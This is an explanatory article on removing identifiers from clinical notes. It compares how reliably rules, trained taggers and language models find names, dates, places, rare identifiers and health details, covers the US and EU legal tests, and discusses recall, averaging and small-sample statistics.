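# Why health information and rare identifiers are harder to remove from text than names, dates and locations

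## Kinds of identifying information and how software removes them

De-identification means removing or replacing the details in a text that could identify a person. Hospitals and researchers apply it mostly to clinical notes, the free text in which doctors and nurses record a patient's condition and care, so that others can study the notes without learning whose they are. Doing this by hand is slow. A clinician gets through about 18,000 words an hour, according to *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008). Researchers have been writing software for the job since the 1990s.

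Anonymisation is a stricter aim than de-identification. It requires that nobody could work out whom the text is about by any means they are reasonably likely to use. Meystre, Friedlin and colleagues (2010), in *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record*, warned against the common use of the two words as synonyms, because de-identified text is "often far from anonymous".

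A short note shows the difference. The patient, the town and the accident are fictional.

> 1. Ruth Marsh of Dunmere, pager 4417, seen 14 March 2025, age 58.
> 2. Works as the falconer at the county airport.
> 3. Known Erdheim-Chester disease, on vemurafenib.
> 4. Left hip pain since the rodeo grandstand collapse that was on the local news.
> 5. Plan: MRI of the pelvis, review in two weeks.

"Ruth Marsh" is a direct identifier, an item that points to one person by itself. The pager number is also a direct identifier, but it is a rare identifier too, because pager numbers seldom occur in notes. Its four digits could just as well be a room or policy number. Thousands of people share the date and the town, so these are indirect identifiers, facts that single someone out only in combination with others. Dates and places are nonetheless grouped with names as the standard identifiers, because they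 appear constantly in familiar forms and both US law and the software handle all three together.

Ruth Marsh's age and job are also indirect identifiers. Her job alone could probably identify her, though, since a county airport is unlikely to employ a second falconer. The grandstand collapse is an indirect identifier because everyone hurt there shares it. The phrase "on the local news" is a contextual cue, which is wording that lets a reader infer an unstated or deleted fact. Anyone who finds the news story can recover the town and the approximate date, even after software has deleted both from line 1.

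The remaining details (the hip pain, the scan, the drug and the diagnosis) are health information. Erdheim-Chester disease, in which certain white blood cells build up in the bones and other organs, is so rare that the diagnosis is also an indirect identifier.

### Two meanings of "protected health information"

Most of the technical literature calls the information to be removed "protected health information", or PHI, a term that causes a good deal of confusion. In US law it means information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person or could reasonably be used to do so. The US health department, HHS, gives the example of a telephone directory, whose names and numbers are not PHI because they have no connection with anyone's health, but would be if they appeared beside a remark that the person attended a certain clinic.

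Engineers usually use "PHI" more narrowly. Meystre and colleagues use it for the 18 items that US law lists for removal, and Neamatullah and colleagues do much the same. A lawyer would count the note's whole statement that Ruth Marsh of Dunmere has Erdheim-Chester disease as PHI, while an engineer would count only "Ruth Marsh", "Dunmere", "4417" and "14 March".

In this narrower usage, an engineer who reports removing 99% of PHI is not claiming to have removed diagnoses, and would normally count deleting one as a mistake. In *Clinical Text De-Identification Research*, Kayaalp, Browne and colleagues (2013) report that their tool at the US National Library of Medicine removed around 99% of the identifiers it covered and kept 99% of the health text that contained no identifiers. Their reasoning follows the law, under which health information separated from the listed identifiers is no longer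 PHI.

### The two US routes

The Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 gives a hospital two ways to treat its data as de-identified.

Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 listed kinds of identifier of the patient or the patient's relatives, employers or household members. The list includes names, places smaller than a state, and dates more exact than a year (together with ages over 89). It also includes telephone, fax, Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers; email, web and IP addresses; vehicle and device identifiers; full-face photographs; and biometric identifiers such as fingerprints. The last item is open-ended and covers any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that what is left could identify the patient.

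The Safe Harbor list does not include diagnoses, drugs, symptoms or test results. Applying Safe Harbor to the note removes the name, the town, the pager number and "14 March". The year and the age may stay, and lines 3 and 5 do not change.

Lines 2 and 4 are harder to judge. In one HHS example, a patient's record lists the occupation "former president of the State University", and HHS concludes that a hospital aware of this must do more than delete the listed identifiers. It reaches the same view about a woman who gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once, where the hospital knew that the press had covered the birth. The grandstand collapse seems similar, since the note mentions press coverage. But the duty depends on what the hospital actually knows, and if it runs software over a hundred thousand notes, nobody there may ever read line 4. HHS also does not expect a hospital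 to assume that recipients can re-identify patients just because it has seen studies of how to do so.

An identifier on the list must be removed from free text just as from any other part of the record, provided that it is recognisable as one. HHS lets an intake note containing only the words "Newark, NJ" keep them, because nobody can tell whether they refer to the patient's home, a previous clinic or the site of a car crash. Doctors' names may also stay, since doctors are not the subjects of the record.

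The other route is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical or scientific experience assesses whether the expected recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or together with other reasonably available information. The expert must find that the risk is "very small" and document the analysis. HHS sets no number for "very small" and requires no particular degree. Some experts put a time limit on their certificates because technology and public data change. An expert can take account of a rare disease or an unusual job, which a fixed list cannot do well, but must estimate how many other people share the patient's details, and this is difficult for free text. HHS acknowledges that data de-identified by either route still carry some risk of identification. Once a hospital has met the requirements of either route, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts what it does with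 the data.

### The EU test, and whether it has changed

EU law has no list of identifiers to remove. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data are anonymous if they do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, set out how to apply this definition in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The board opened the draft to public comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

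The board asks whether the information relates to a person and, if so, whether that person is identified or identifiable by means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. If the answer to either question is no, the data is anonymous. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which does not require a name. The board gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. For data to be anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero.

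The EDPB reads "means" broadly, to include a web search or hiring somebody with the right skills. The people who might try to identify someone may include neighbours, colleagues and investigative journalists, and the EDPB advises against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. For a data set, it proposes checking whether a person's record can be isolated, whether it can be linked to other data, and whether facts about the person can be inferred. If none of these is possible, the data are anonymous, and if any is possible, the data need further analysis.

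After the four Safe Harbor items are removed, the note still describes a 58-year-old airport falconer hurt in a grandstand collapse that made the local news. One web search might be enough to identify the patient. A hospital could defend the note as de-identified in the United States, at least if no one there had noticed this risk, but it would have a hard time calling the same text anonymous in the EU.

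On 4 September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), a case about the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency responsible for failing banks. The agency had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español and passed some of them to the auditing firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, a technique called pseudonymisation. In a press release, the court's staff summarised the holding that pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person". If the recipient has no realistic way of identifying anyone, the data may be anonymous in the recipient's hands while remaining personal for the sender. The court also held that the agency's duty to tell people where their comments were going depended on the agency's own position when it collected them, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

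The ruling therefore clarified whose viewpoint counts and kept the standard of reasonably likely means. It complicates older summaries such as *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025), which stated a few months earlier that de-identified data remain personal data in the UK and the EU. That is still true for a hospital that keeps the originals. For an independent research institute that receives only the de-identified notes, the EDPB now asks what the institute itself could find out.

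The other development is a proposed change to the GDPR's definition of personal data, which has not become law. The European Commission published it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, data that could be used to identify someone would not necessarily count as personal under the change. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected in a joint opinion of 10 February 2026, which National Law Review covered. The member states then rejected the change and kept the existing wording, White reports. They announced their position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and negotiations cannot start before then. As of December 2026, the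 existing definition still applies, interpreted in light of the 2025 ruling.

### Three families of tool

De-identification software falls into three families, which differ in where their information about identifiers comes from. Line 1 of the note can illustrate how each works: "Ruth Marsh of Dunmere, pager 4417, seen 14 March 2025, age 58."

**Rules and dictionaries.** Programmers write down in advance what identifiers look like. For example, the program that Neamatullah and colleagues built for nursing notes would work roughly as follows on line 1.

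1. It splits the line into words.
2. It compares the text with number patterns. "14 March 2025" fits a date pattern. "4417" fits nothing very distinctive, and the program picks it out because the word "pager" stands in front of it.
3. It looks up the remaining words in lists of first names, surnames, hospitals and local towns. "Dunmere" is caught if someone has put it on the list of towns.
4. It checks doubtful cases against their neighbours. "Marsh" is a surname and also an ordinary English word, so the program treats it as ambiguous, and removes it here because it follows a first name.
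5. It stores "Ruth" and "Marsh" and searches the patient's other notes for them, since a later mention may lack any such clue.

The program also holds lists of medical terms so that it doesn't mistake phrases like "Erdheim-Chester disease" for people's names. Programs of this kind need little or no marked-up text, and anyone who finds a gap can add a rule. But Meystre and colleagues note that the rules take experts months to write and transfer poorly between hospitals. The program will also miss a date written as 12.20.2001 if no rule allows for full stops.

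**Trained taggers** learn to find identifiers from a large set of notes in which people have marked them. Computer scientists call this task named-entity recognition. Each marked stretch of text is a span, so "Ruth Marsh" is one span and "Dunmere" another. Given a new line, the tagger splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a set of numbers that represents each token and its surroundings. It uses those numbers to score every possible label for the token and keeps the label with the highest score. It labels both "Ruth" and "Marsh" as *name* and merges them into one span, and it labels "seen" as *not an identifier*. It can label "Dunmere" as *place* without having the word on a list, because "Dunmere" has a capital letter and follows a name and the word "of". Older taggers relied on clues that their designers chose, such as capitalisation, word length and neighbouring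 words. Newer ones start from BERT, a general language model that developers then train further on marked notes.

**Large language models** can be told what to remove. The operator asks in ordinary language for every name, place, date and contact number to be replaced by a label, often adds a worked example, and puts the note after it. The model generates its answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. A good answer to line 1 would be "[NAME] of [PLACE], pager [NUMBER], seen [DATE], age 58." Nobody has to mark up thousands of notes, and the operator can extend the request by naming another kind of information. To remove the falconer, a language model needs only a sentence about unusual occupations, while a tagger would need marked examples of them. However, a model that writes the note out again can change the clinical text, so somebody has to compare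 the two versions.

Software of every family must replace the identifiers it removes with either labels or invented substitutes, such as "Helen Brandt" for "Ruth Marsh". Ford and colleagues note that with substitutes, an approach known as "hidden in plain sight", a reader cannot easily tell a real name the tool missed from the false ones around it.

### Recall and precision

To score a tool, researchers compare its output with a gold standard, the same text marked by people. Suppose the gold standard for the note has four spans to remove: "Ruth Marsh", "Dunmere", "4417" and "14 March". A tool removes the name, the town and the date but misses the pager number. It also deletes "Erdheim-Chester" and "vemurafenib", which it mistakes for names.

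Recall is the share of items needing removal that the tool removed, here three out of four, or 75%. Precision is the share of removed items that needed removal, here three out of five, or 60%. The two unnecessary removals are called over-redactions.

Recall depends on the unit counted. Neamatullah and colleagues count words, which raises the recall in this example to five words out of six, or 83%, although the pager number is just as exposed. Ford and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, counting the documents with at least one missed identifier, and the note fails on that measure. The gold standard is also imperfect. When Neamatullah and colleagues had clinicians mark nursing notes, one clinician working alone found 81% of the identifiers on average, with individual results from 63% to 94%. It took three clinicians to reach 98%, and the team added a software check and a fourth clinician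 before they trusted the result.

Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, tested all three families on the same hospital discharge summaries.

| Tool | Family | Recall | Precision | Words per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pyDeid | Rules and dictionaries | 68% | 67% | 4,490 |
| ClinicalBERT | Trained tagger | 99% | 99% | 2,446 |
| Llama-70B | Instructed language model | 97% | 75% | 10 |
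| Qwen-72B | Instructed language model | 97% | 80% | 8 |

The test probably favored the tagger somewhat. ClinicalBERT had already learned from notes in the same database, and the researchers trained it further on 1,000 more. They had also filled the blanks in the notes with computer-generated names and numbers, which are likely to be tidier than real ones. The rule-based tool had no such preparation, though it reached a recall of 95% in an earlier test that Zambare and colleagues cite. The two language models worked from a single example, and both are much weaker than the models of late 2026. The families differed most plainly in speed, with Llama-70B taking about three and a half hours to process 100 notes.

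Most people in the field would accept lower precision in exchange for higher recall. When software removes too much, the researcher loses a word or a phrase, and the hospital can check the original if it matters. A missed name may expose a patient's illness to a neighbour or an employer, and the hospital cannot recall a file that others have already copied. Neamatullah and colleagues stated this priority openly and accepted that some useful text would be lost. HHS likewise tells hospitals that the usefulness of the data does not affect whether they have met the legal standard.

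The preference for recall becomes absurd at the extreme, because a program that deletes everything has perfect recall. Some real systems have come fairly close to this. In one experiment in *Improved de-identification of physician notes through integrative modeling* (2013), a classifier trained only to separate identifiers from medical terms reached 94% recall but 12% precision, so about seven of every eight items it flagged were not identifiers. An early program by the pathologist Jules Berman kept only recognised medical terms and common connecting words, and replaced everything else with asterisks. Berman conceded that the result was hard to read.

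Over-redaction seems to do less harm in ordinary use. Zambare and colleagues had a language model check how much clinical information survived in the processed notes, and every tool in the table scored 98% or more, including those with a precision of 67% to 80%. Most of what those tools wrongly deleted evidently had little medical value.

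## How well each kind of information is found

A single recall figure for all identifiers doesn't show which kinds a tool misses. If a tool finds 99% of identifiers, the remaining 1% could be scattered dates or nearly every pager number in the collection. Several research teams have therefore measured recall separately for names, dates, phone numbers and other kinds. Their tools usually find names and dates best. They do worse on hospital names, occupations and employers, especially in notes from a hospital that supplied none of the training text. These teams did not measure recall for diagnoses or for many of the rarest identifiers.

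### Nursing notes in 2008

In an early study that broke down results by kind of identifier, Neamatullah and colleagues ran their program of rules and dictionaries over 2,434 nursing notes containing 1,779 identifiers. It found all 54 patient names and three of the four ages over 89, but only one of the three identifiers they had classed as "undefined" and neither of the two patient initials. Overall recall was about 97% on these notes and 94% on a separate test set.

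The program compared well with people. It beat the 81% average of clinicians working alone and roughly equalled pairs of clinicians, who found 94%.

### Four recent tests

Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, tested four purpose-built de-identification tools and five general language models on 3,650 radiology and histopathology (tissue analysis) reports from a group of hospitals in Oxford. Two clinicians marked each report. Microsoft's de-identification service had the best balance of recall and precision. It found 95.0% of all identifiers, including 97.6% of names, 98.1% of dates, 97.2% of phone numbers and 91.3% of medical record numbers.

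Other systems' results varied much more between kinds of information. A tagger called AnonCAT found 98.1% of names but only 23.6% of phone numbers, because it did not recognise the hospitals' internal extensions and pager numbers. After further training on 365 local records, it found 98.7% of phone numbers but only 78.5% of names. The small language model Llama-3-8B found every name, but even in its best run, only 8% of the words it deleted were identifiers.

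The Oxford figure for names mostly reflects staff names, since only 31 of the 6,901 names belonged to patients or their relatives. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not judge recall on patient names. They also did not score any kind of identifier that made up less than 1% of the total, such as email addresses. The records contained no fax numbers, health plan numbers, device numbers or IP addresses.

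One clinician in Oxford found 98.6% of the identifiers, more than the Microsoft service and well above the 81% that Neamatullah and colleagues reported for clinicians in 2008. The two human figures are not quite comparable. The Oxford team measured one clinician against a senior colleague, while Neamatullah and colleagues measured each clinician against a consensus of several people, which leaves more identifiers to miss. Every disagreement in Oxford arose because one clinician had failed to notice a word, not because the two disagreed about whether it was an identifier.

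Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026), in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, trained a tagger on 4,470 Dutch-language notes from Antwerp University Hospital. They tested it on 300 other notes from the same hospital, in which two physician-researchers had independently marked the identifying information and then resolved their disagreements. The tagger found 98.9% of the identifying characters. Its recall was 100% for patient names and 99.9% for dates, but 72.7% for professions and 21.4% for organisations outside health care, such as employers, schools and clubs.

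The Antwerp test was easier than most real uses because the training and test notes came from the same hospital. On 100 notes from a general practice, the tagger's recall fell to 87.0%. The software also searched each note for the patient and staff names in the data filed with it. This search hardly helped the tagger, which reached 98.8% without it, but it raised the recall of a rule-based program from 78.5% to 88.0%.

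The two Antwerp physicians found 98.8% and 98.5% of the identifying text, about as much as the tagger. Both had helped to write the gold standard, so these figures probably overstate how well they did. Even so, one found 73.8% of the professions and the other only 47.8%. People also overlook professions, or disagree about what counts as one.

The remaining two tests come from Stanford. For *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) chose 1,381 notes to cover a wide range of patients and document types. A language model proposed the identifiers, two trained reviewers checked each note, and a senior annotator settled disagreements, producing a gold standard of 10,229 spans in nine categories. It may be missing identifiers that language models tend to overlook, which would inflate the scores of the language models tested. The best of the four, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 98% of dates and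 97% of staff names but only 66% of locations.

In *TIDE 2.0*, Posada, Datta and Desai (October 2026) tested a much smaller tagger, which they had trained on about 13,000 notes in which a related model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had marked the identifiers. They tested it on the SHIELD notes from Stanford and on i2b2 2014, a standard benchmark of 1,304 notes from another US institution. Overall recall was 88% on SHIELD and 77% on i2b2. Recall on hospital names fell from 79% to 39%, and on phone numbers from 85% to 56%. Recall on dates fell less, from 94% to 85%.

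The table gives one tool's recall on each of the four collections. A dash means that the researchers gave no separate figure.

| Kind of information | Kuo and colleagues: Oxford reports, Microsoft service | Hellemans and colleagues: Antwerp notes, local tagger | Posada and colleagues: Stanford notes (SHIELD), Gemini 2.5 Pro | Posada and colleagues: i2b2 notes, TIDE 2.0 tagger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
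| Patient names | – | 100% | 95% | 79% |
| Staff names | 98% | 99% | 97% | 85% |
| Dates | 98% | 99.9% | 98% | 85% |
| Phone numbers | 97% | 99.8% | 97% | 56% |
| Record and other ID numbers | 91% | 97% | 95% | 64% |
| Ages | – | 99% | 91% | 68% |
| Addresses and places | – | 100% | 66% | 65% |
| Hospitals and other care organisations | – | 95% | 91% | 39% |
| Professions | – | 73% | – | – |
| Other organisations | – | 21% | – | – |
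| Diagnoses | – | – | – | – |

The Antwerp figures for ID numbers and addresses cover only the patient's own. The Antwerp figure for phone numbers includes other contact details, and the one for ages includes dates of birth. All the language models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Models from late 2026 may well do better, particularly on the kinds of information that depend on context.

### What counts as found

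The columns also differ in how the researchers counted. Kuo and colleagues counted words and Hellemans and colleagues counted characters, and both counted removed text as found, whatever label the tool gave it. The Stanford teams counted whole spans, and a span counted as found only if the tool gave it the right category and matched its extent to within a set margin.

That choice can change a score greatly. Both Stanford papers appear to report on the same tagger, with identical results on the SHIELD notes. On the i2b2 notes, its recall on ages is 1% in the SHIELD paper and 68% in the TIDE 2.0 paper. The i2b2 annotators marked only the number in an age, such as "58", while Stanford's annotators marked the whole phrase, such as "58 years old". Under the overlap rule, nearly every age counted as a miss until the team extended the i2b2 marks to include the unit. Recall on locations also rose,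 from 26% to 65%, after the team joined streets, towns and postcodes into whole addresses.

Something similar partly explains the low score for locations on the SHIELD notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 66% of the location spans but 90% of the tokens in them. It evidently removed most of the text in most addresses but often got the boundaries wrong. How much this matters depends on what is left, since a house number can reveal much more than the word "Street".

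The TIDE 2.0 software found 77% of the i2b2 spans across all nine categories. The average note has about 21 identifiers, so that would mean nearly five failures per note. But when Posada and colleagues ignored the labels, the software covered 95% of the identifying characters, so many of those failures must have been wrong boundaries or wrong labels on text that it did remove. Like counting words, counting characters gives little weight to short identifiers, so a missed pager number barely lowers the score.

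### Two ways of averaging

Researchers commonly combine recall on several kinds of identifier into either a micro-average or a macro-average. The micro-average, which is the usual overall score, is the share of all identifier spans that the tool found. It equals the sum of *w* × *r* over all kinds, where *w* is a kind's share of all spans and *r* is the recall on that kind, so common kinds dominate it. The macro-average is the plain mean of the recall figures, so every kind counts equally however rare it is.

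Suppose a collection contains 1,000 spans: 720 dates, 200 names, 60 phone numbers and 20 occupations. A tool finds 713 dates (99%), 196 names (98%), 54 phone numbers (90%) and 6 occupations (30%). It has found 969 of the 1,000 spans, so the micro-average is 96.9%. The macro-average is 79%.

If the tool stopped finding any occupations, the micro-average would fall to 96.3%. If instead its recall on dates fell from 99% to 97%, it would miss another 15 dates and the micro-average would fall to 95.4%. By this measure, a slight decline on dates is worse than finding no occupations, so a developer who tunes a tool to raise the overall score will focus on dates.

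The i2b2 results also show how a category's share of the spans affects overall recall. Dates make up 46% of the i2b2 spans and hospital names 8.5%. Overall recall fell from 88% to 77%, and Posada and colleagues found that hospital names accounted for 3.4 percentage points of the fall and dates for 3.7, even though recall on hospital names had halved and recall on dates had fallen by only nine points.

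Macro-averages have the opposite fault of giving rare kinds too much weight. The Antwerp tagger's score falls from 98.9% to about 92% if each of the 14 kinds in the test counts equally. But one kind, organisations outside health care, had only seven of the 4,269 spans. Without those seven, the macro-average would be 97%.

A macro-average also depends on which kinds of information the researchers include. Two radiology taggers in the TIDE 2.0 comparison had no label for ages, locations or web addresses, so they scored zero on all three. One had a macro-average of 55% over all nine categories and 83% over the six it could label. Neither average includes kinds of information that the annotators never marked. The only safe practice is to read the figures for each kind alongside the number of spans.

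### How little a few spans can prove

Seven spans are too few to support most conclusions. If a tool finds two of the seven, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 71%. Even if it finds all seven, the result shows only that its recall is probably above 65%. The Antwerp figure of 21.4% is therefore good evidence that the tagger is unreliable on employers and schools, but not of how unreliable it is. The 31 professions are a little more informative, since a score of 72.7% on that many spans is compatible with a true recall of about 50% to 85%.

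The web and email addresses in i2b2 show how unstable such scores are. The SHIELD paper gives the tagger's recall on them as 80%, and the TIDE 2.0 paper gives it as 57%. The tagger found four of five spans in the first case and four of seven in the second, because the team had added web addresses to a category that previously held only email addresses. Posada and colleagues put a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 100% around the 57% and declined to interpret it.

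To be 95% confident that its tool finds more than 99% of patient names, a hospital needs to test it on 299 names, and the tool must find every one. If the true recall were only 99%, the chance of finding all *n* names would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. If the tool misses one name, the hospital needs a test with 473 names in total and no other misses.

The Antwerp tagger's perfect score on 337 patient names just meets this threshold. The 2008 program's 54 out of 54 does not, and shows only that its recall on patient names was probably above about 95%. The calculation also treats each name as an independent trial, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A tool that doesn't recognize a clinic's abbreviation will miss it every time it appears in a note, so ten misses may amount to one piece of evidence. For this reason, Posada and colleagues calculated their confidence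 intervals by resampling whole notes instead of single spans.

A study of ordinary size can't collect the required number of examples of the rare kinds. The Antwerp test notes contained about five dates each, so some 60 notes would supply 299 dates. At a rate of seven organisations per 300 notes, the same test for employers and schools would take nearly 13,000 notes, and physicians would have to read all of them. A team could instead search for notes likely to contain the rare kind, but the search would tend to find the easy cases.

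### Whether names, dates and locations really come first

Names and dates are found most reliably in these tests, but only by a small margin on familiar notes. In Antwerp, the tagger found contact details and patients' addresses as reliably as names. Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well on phone numbers as on staff names, and as well on ID numbers as on patient names. The gap is wider when a tool is used on another hospital's notes. On the i2b2 notes, recall was 85% for both staff names and dates and 79% for patient names, and no other kind exceeded 68%. A tool that has learned the local format can evidently find phone and record numbers easily enough.

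Locations belong in the leading group only with qualification. Much depends on whether hospital names count as locations, and research teams differ on this. Kuo and colleagues put hospital names in a catch-all category with staff members' professional details. That category made up 27% of all identifiers, but the paper's main breakdown of recall by kind leaves it out. The Stanford teams score hospitals separately. Merging hospitals with locations would have lowered their recall on locations from 65% to about 47% for the TIDE 2.0 tagger on i2b2, but raised it from 66% to about 83% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the SHIELD notes. The local tagger found home addresses in Antwerp easily, but OpenAI's general-purpose privacy filter found only 36% of the text in them and 13% of the text in the names of health care organisations.

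The evidence on rare identifiers is thinner than the title's comparison suggests. The few available results also suggest they are harder to remove: one of three "undefined" items in 2008, 23.6% of phone numbers for an unadapted tagger faced with internal extensions, and 21.4% of outside organisations in Antwerp. But each result comes from either a tiny sample or a single tool. Larger categories may also hide weaknesses. The Stanford researchers merged device numbers, health plan numbers and user names with medical record numbers under the heading "ID". A tool could miss every device number and still score well on "ID", because medical record numbers are much more common. The researchers also didn't score the professions and general organisations marked in i2b2, since neither is on the Safe Harbor list.

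None of these studies reports recall for diagnoses, because the annotators did not mark them for removal. Kuo and colleagues treated it as over-redaction when small language models deleted diagnoses. The tests therefore cannot show that health information is harder to detect than names, since nobody had set the tools to remove it.

All of these schemes left some room for an identifying medical detail. The Oxford team had a category for any other unique characteristic, following the last item on the Safe Harbor list, and used it for organisation names and professional details. The Stanford team's instructions to the language models included an "other" category for unique identifying characteristics, which the team did not score. The Antwerp guideline had a label for exceptional content that could identify someone, with instructions to use it as little as possible. The 14 other labels account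 for all 4,269 spans in the gold standard, so the two physicians never used this label in the 300 notes.

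## Why names, dates and addresses are easier to find, and when they are missed

Names, dates and addresses are easier for software to find because they often have a regular format, appear on lists that a program can check, and have telltale words beside them, and because marked-up notes contain thousands of examples. Tools miss an individual name or date far more often when it lacks some of these properties.

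### Four properties that help a detector

In *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* (2020), Hartman, Howell and colleagues describe a tagger they built at Google that uses all four. It would process line 1 of the fictional note, "Ruth Marsh of Dunmere, pager 4417, seen 14 March 2025, age 58", roughly as follows.

1. It puts each token in lower case and replaces every digit with a zero. "14 March 2025" becomes "00 march 0000", the same as any other two-digit date in March.
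2. It looks up each token in a table of 2.2 million words that assigns 200 numbers to each. Similar words have similar numbers, so "Ruth" lies close to other first names. The table does much the same job as a list of names, although nobody compiled it as one.
3. It adds 25 numbers for the token's spelling, and a marker for capital letters. These help with words missing from the table, which may include "Dunmere".
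4. It combines each token's numbers with those of its neighbours on both sides. This is how it can label "London" as a person's name in "Mr. Jack London was examined".
5. Instead of labelling each token separately, it chooses the sequence of labels that fits together best.

The tagger learns how much weight to give each clue from its training notes. The i2b2 2014 benchmark, on which the Google team trained one version of the tagger, contains about 12,500 dates, 7,000 names and 4,400 locations. It has far fewer examples of rare identifiers. In *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes*, Moore, Ranisau and colleagues (2023) counted 19,701 tokens in dates and 14 in device numbers in the benchmark's test notes.

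Rule-based programs use the same properties without training. De-ID, an early commercial program that Meystre and colleagues reviewed, also took the patient's name from the top of the report and searched for it in the rest of the text.

Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, measured some of these contributions separately, using half of the Boston nursing notes from the 2008 study. Patterns alone, which rely on an identifier's shape, found only 26% of the identifiers. A trained tagger alone found 87%, and a language model 96%. Adding census lists of names and places to the language model and the patterns raised recall only from 96.3% to 96.7% and lowered precision from 72% to 52%, presumably because many surnames and town names are also ordinary words.

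Burkin's other test shows how much neighbouring words matter. It used discharge summaries from the same hospital, with the original identifiers blanked out. A program filled each blank according to the words around it, for example by putting a clinician's surname after "Dr.". Where those words gave no clue, it inserted a first name or surname, because all 100 such blanks that Burkin sampled had stood for names. The Stanford/Penn de-identifier, an openly available clinical tagger, found over 99% of the identifiers with a recognisable clue but only 41% of the names without one. Some inserted names may have read oddly in their sentences, which would exaggerate the difference. A language model combined with patterns found 87% of the names without a clue.

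### Ambiguous names, initials and misspellings

The surname "Marsh" is harder to find without a first name like "Ruth" in front of it. In "Marsh reports less pain", the capital letter doesn't distinguish the name from the ordinary word, because every sentence starts with a capital. "May" is harder still, since it can be a name, a month or a verb.

Xiao, Pollard and colleagues (2023), in *In the Name of Fairness*, inserted names into 100 templates made from discharge notes and ran nine tools over the resulting 16,000 notes. The names the tools missed most often usually had another meaning in English. The two hardest to detect were An Dizon and An Son, and Cleveland Spikes came fifth. Recall was also low in templates with long blocks of medication history, where a name may appear among drugs and doses with no sentence around it.

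Hartman and colleagues examined their tagger's errors on the i2b2 2014 notes and found that it had missed only 14 names. Nine were dictionary words, such as "Guy" and "Strong", three were doctors' initials, one was the "I" at the end of a patient's name, and one was a marking error.

Some surnames are also the names of diseases. "Parkinson to review" could refer to a neurologist, while "Parkinson's, stable" refers to a condition. Hartman and colleagues give the example of a patient referred to "Alzheimer's clinic". A general tool treats the word as the disease and leaves it in, which is wrong at a hospital where a Dr Alzheimer runs the clinic. A tool that mistakes a disease for a surname deletes a diagnosis.

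A name can also be hard to recognise when it only resembles another word. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. They put each name into two-sentence texts that could refer to either the person or the similarly named thing. One example uses the surname Adomite, which is close to the mineral adamite, in a text about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site.

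Twelve language models found between 59% and 87% of these names, while eleven of them found at least 96% of common American first names. Names resembling minerals were the hardest to find, and GPT-5 found only 12% of them. The models often left such names out of their answers. They tended to label names resembling organisations as organisations, so a de-identification tool might still remove them.

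These texts are deliberately difficult. Human volunteers correctly classified only 66% of a selection of the names, compared with 97% of common names. Newer models do much better. Pham and colleagues report in an addendum that Google's Gemini 3.0 models found 92% to 93% of the names.

The 2008 program missed initials both times they appeared. Almost nothing distinguishes them from the many two-letter abbreviations in clinical notes: "RM" could be Ruth Marsh or "room".

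Spelling mistakes cause lists and patterns to fail. Kuo and colleagues name this as a weakness of tools that rely on local dictionaries. In *De-identification of clinical notes with pseudo-labeling* (2025), a team that had written 51 patterns for radiology reports acknowledged that typing errors also cause problems for patterns, and that patterns cannot distinguish different words with the same spelling. A tagger that uses context has a better chance of catching "Ruht Marsh of Dunmere", because the surname and place are spelled correctly. Typing errors in ordinary words can cause over-redaction. The Google tagger labelled "Interesetd" as a name in a remark about a patient's interest in giving up smoking.

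### Relative dates

A relative date has no regular format. "Seen the day after her birthday" contains no digits and no month, but anyone who knows the patient's birthday can work out the date of the visit. Conversely, if the visit date "14 March" remains elsewhere in the note, a reader can work out that her birthday is 13 March.

Tools are mostly set up to find calendar dates. Zambare and colleagues asked their large language models for dates "in any format", but every example they gave was a calendar date such as 12/12/1999. Burkin's software deliberately keeps a weekday that stands alone, on the grounds that Safe Harbor permits it. Neither study measured recall on relative dates, so their good results on dates are weak evidence of how well the tools find them.

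### The nursing notes where a tagger found 39% of names

Moore and colleagues ran six tools on the same collections of notes, and one of their results has become a standard warning about trained taggers. A tagger based on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and trained on the i2b2 2014 notes found 39% of the names in the Boston nursing notes. Two programs built from rules and dictionaries, PyDeID and the program of Neamatullah and colleagues, found 97%. This PyDeID is separate from the similarly named tool that Zambare and colleagues tested.

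The table gives recall on names in four of the collections.

| Collection | RoBERTa tagger | PyDeID | Neamatullah and colleagues' program |
|---|---|---|---|
| i2b2 2014 test notes | 72.2% | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| Boston nursing notes | 38.6% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| i2b2 2006 discharge summaries | 62.5% | 47.2% | 38.8% |
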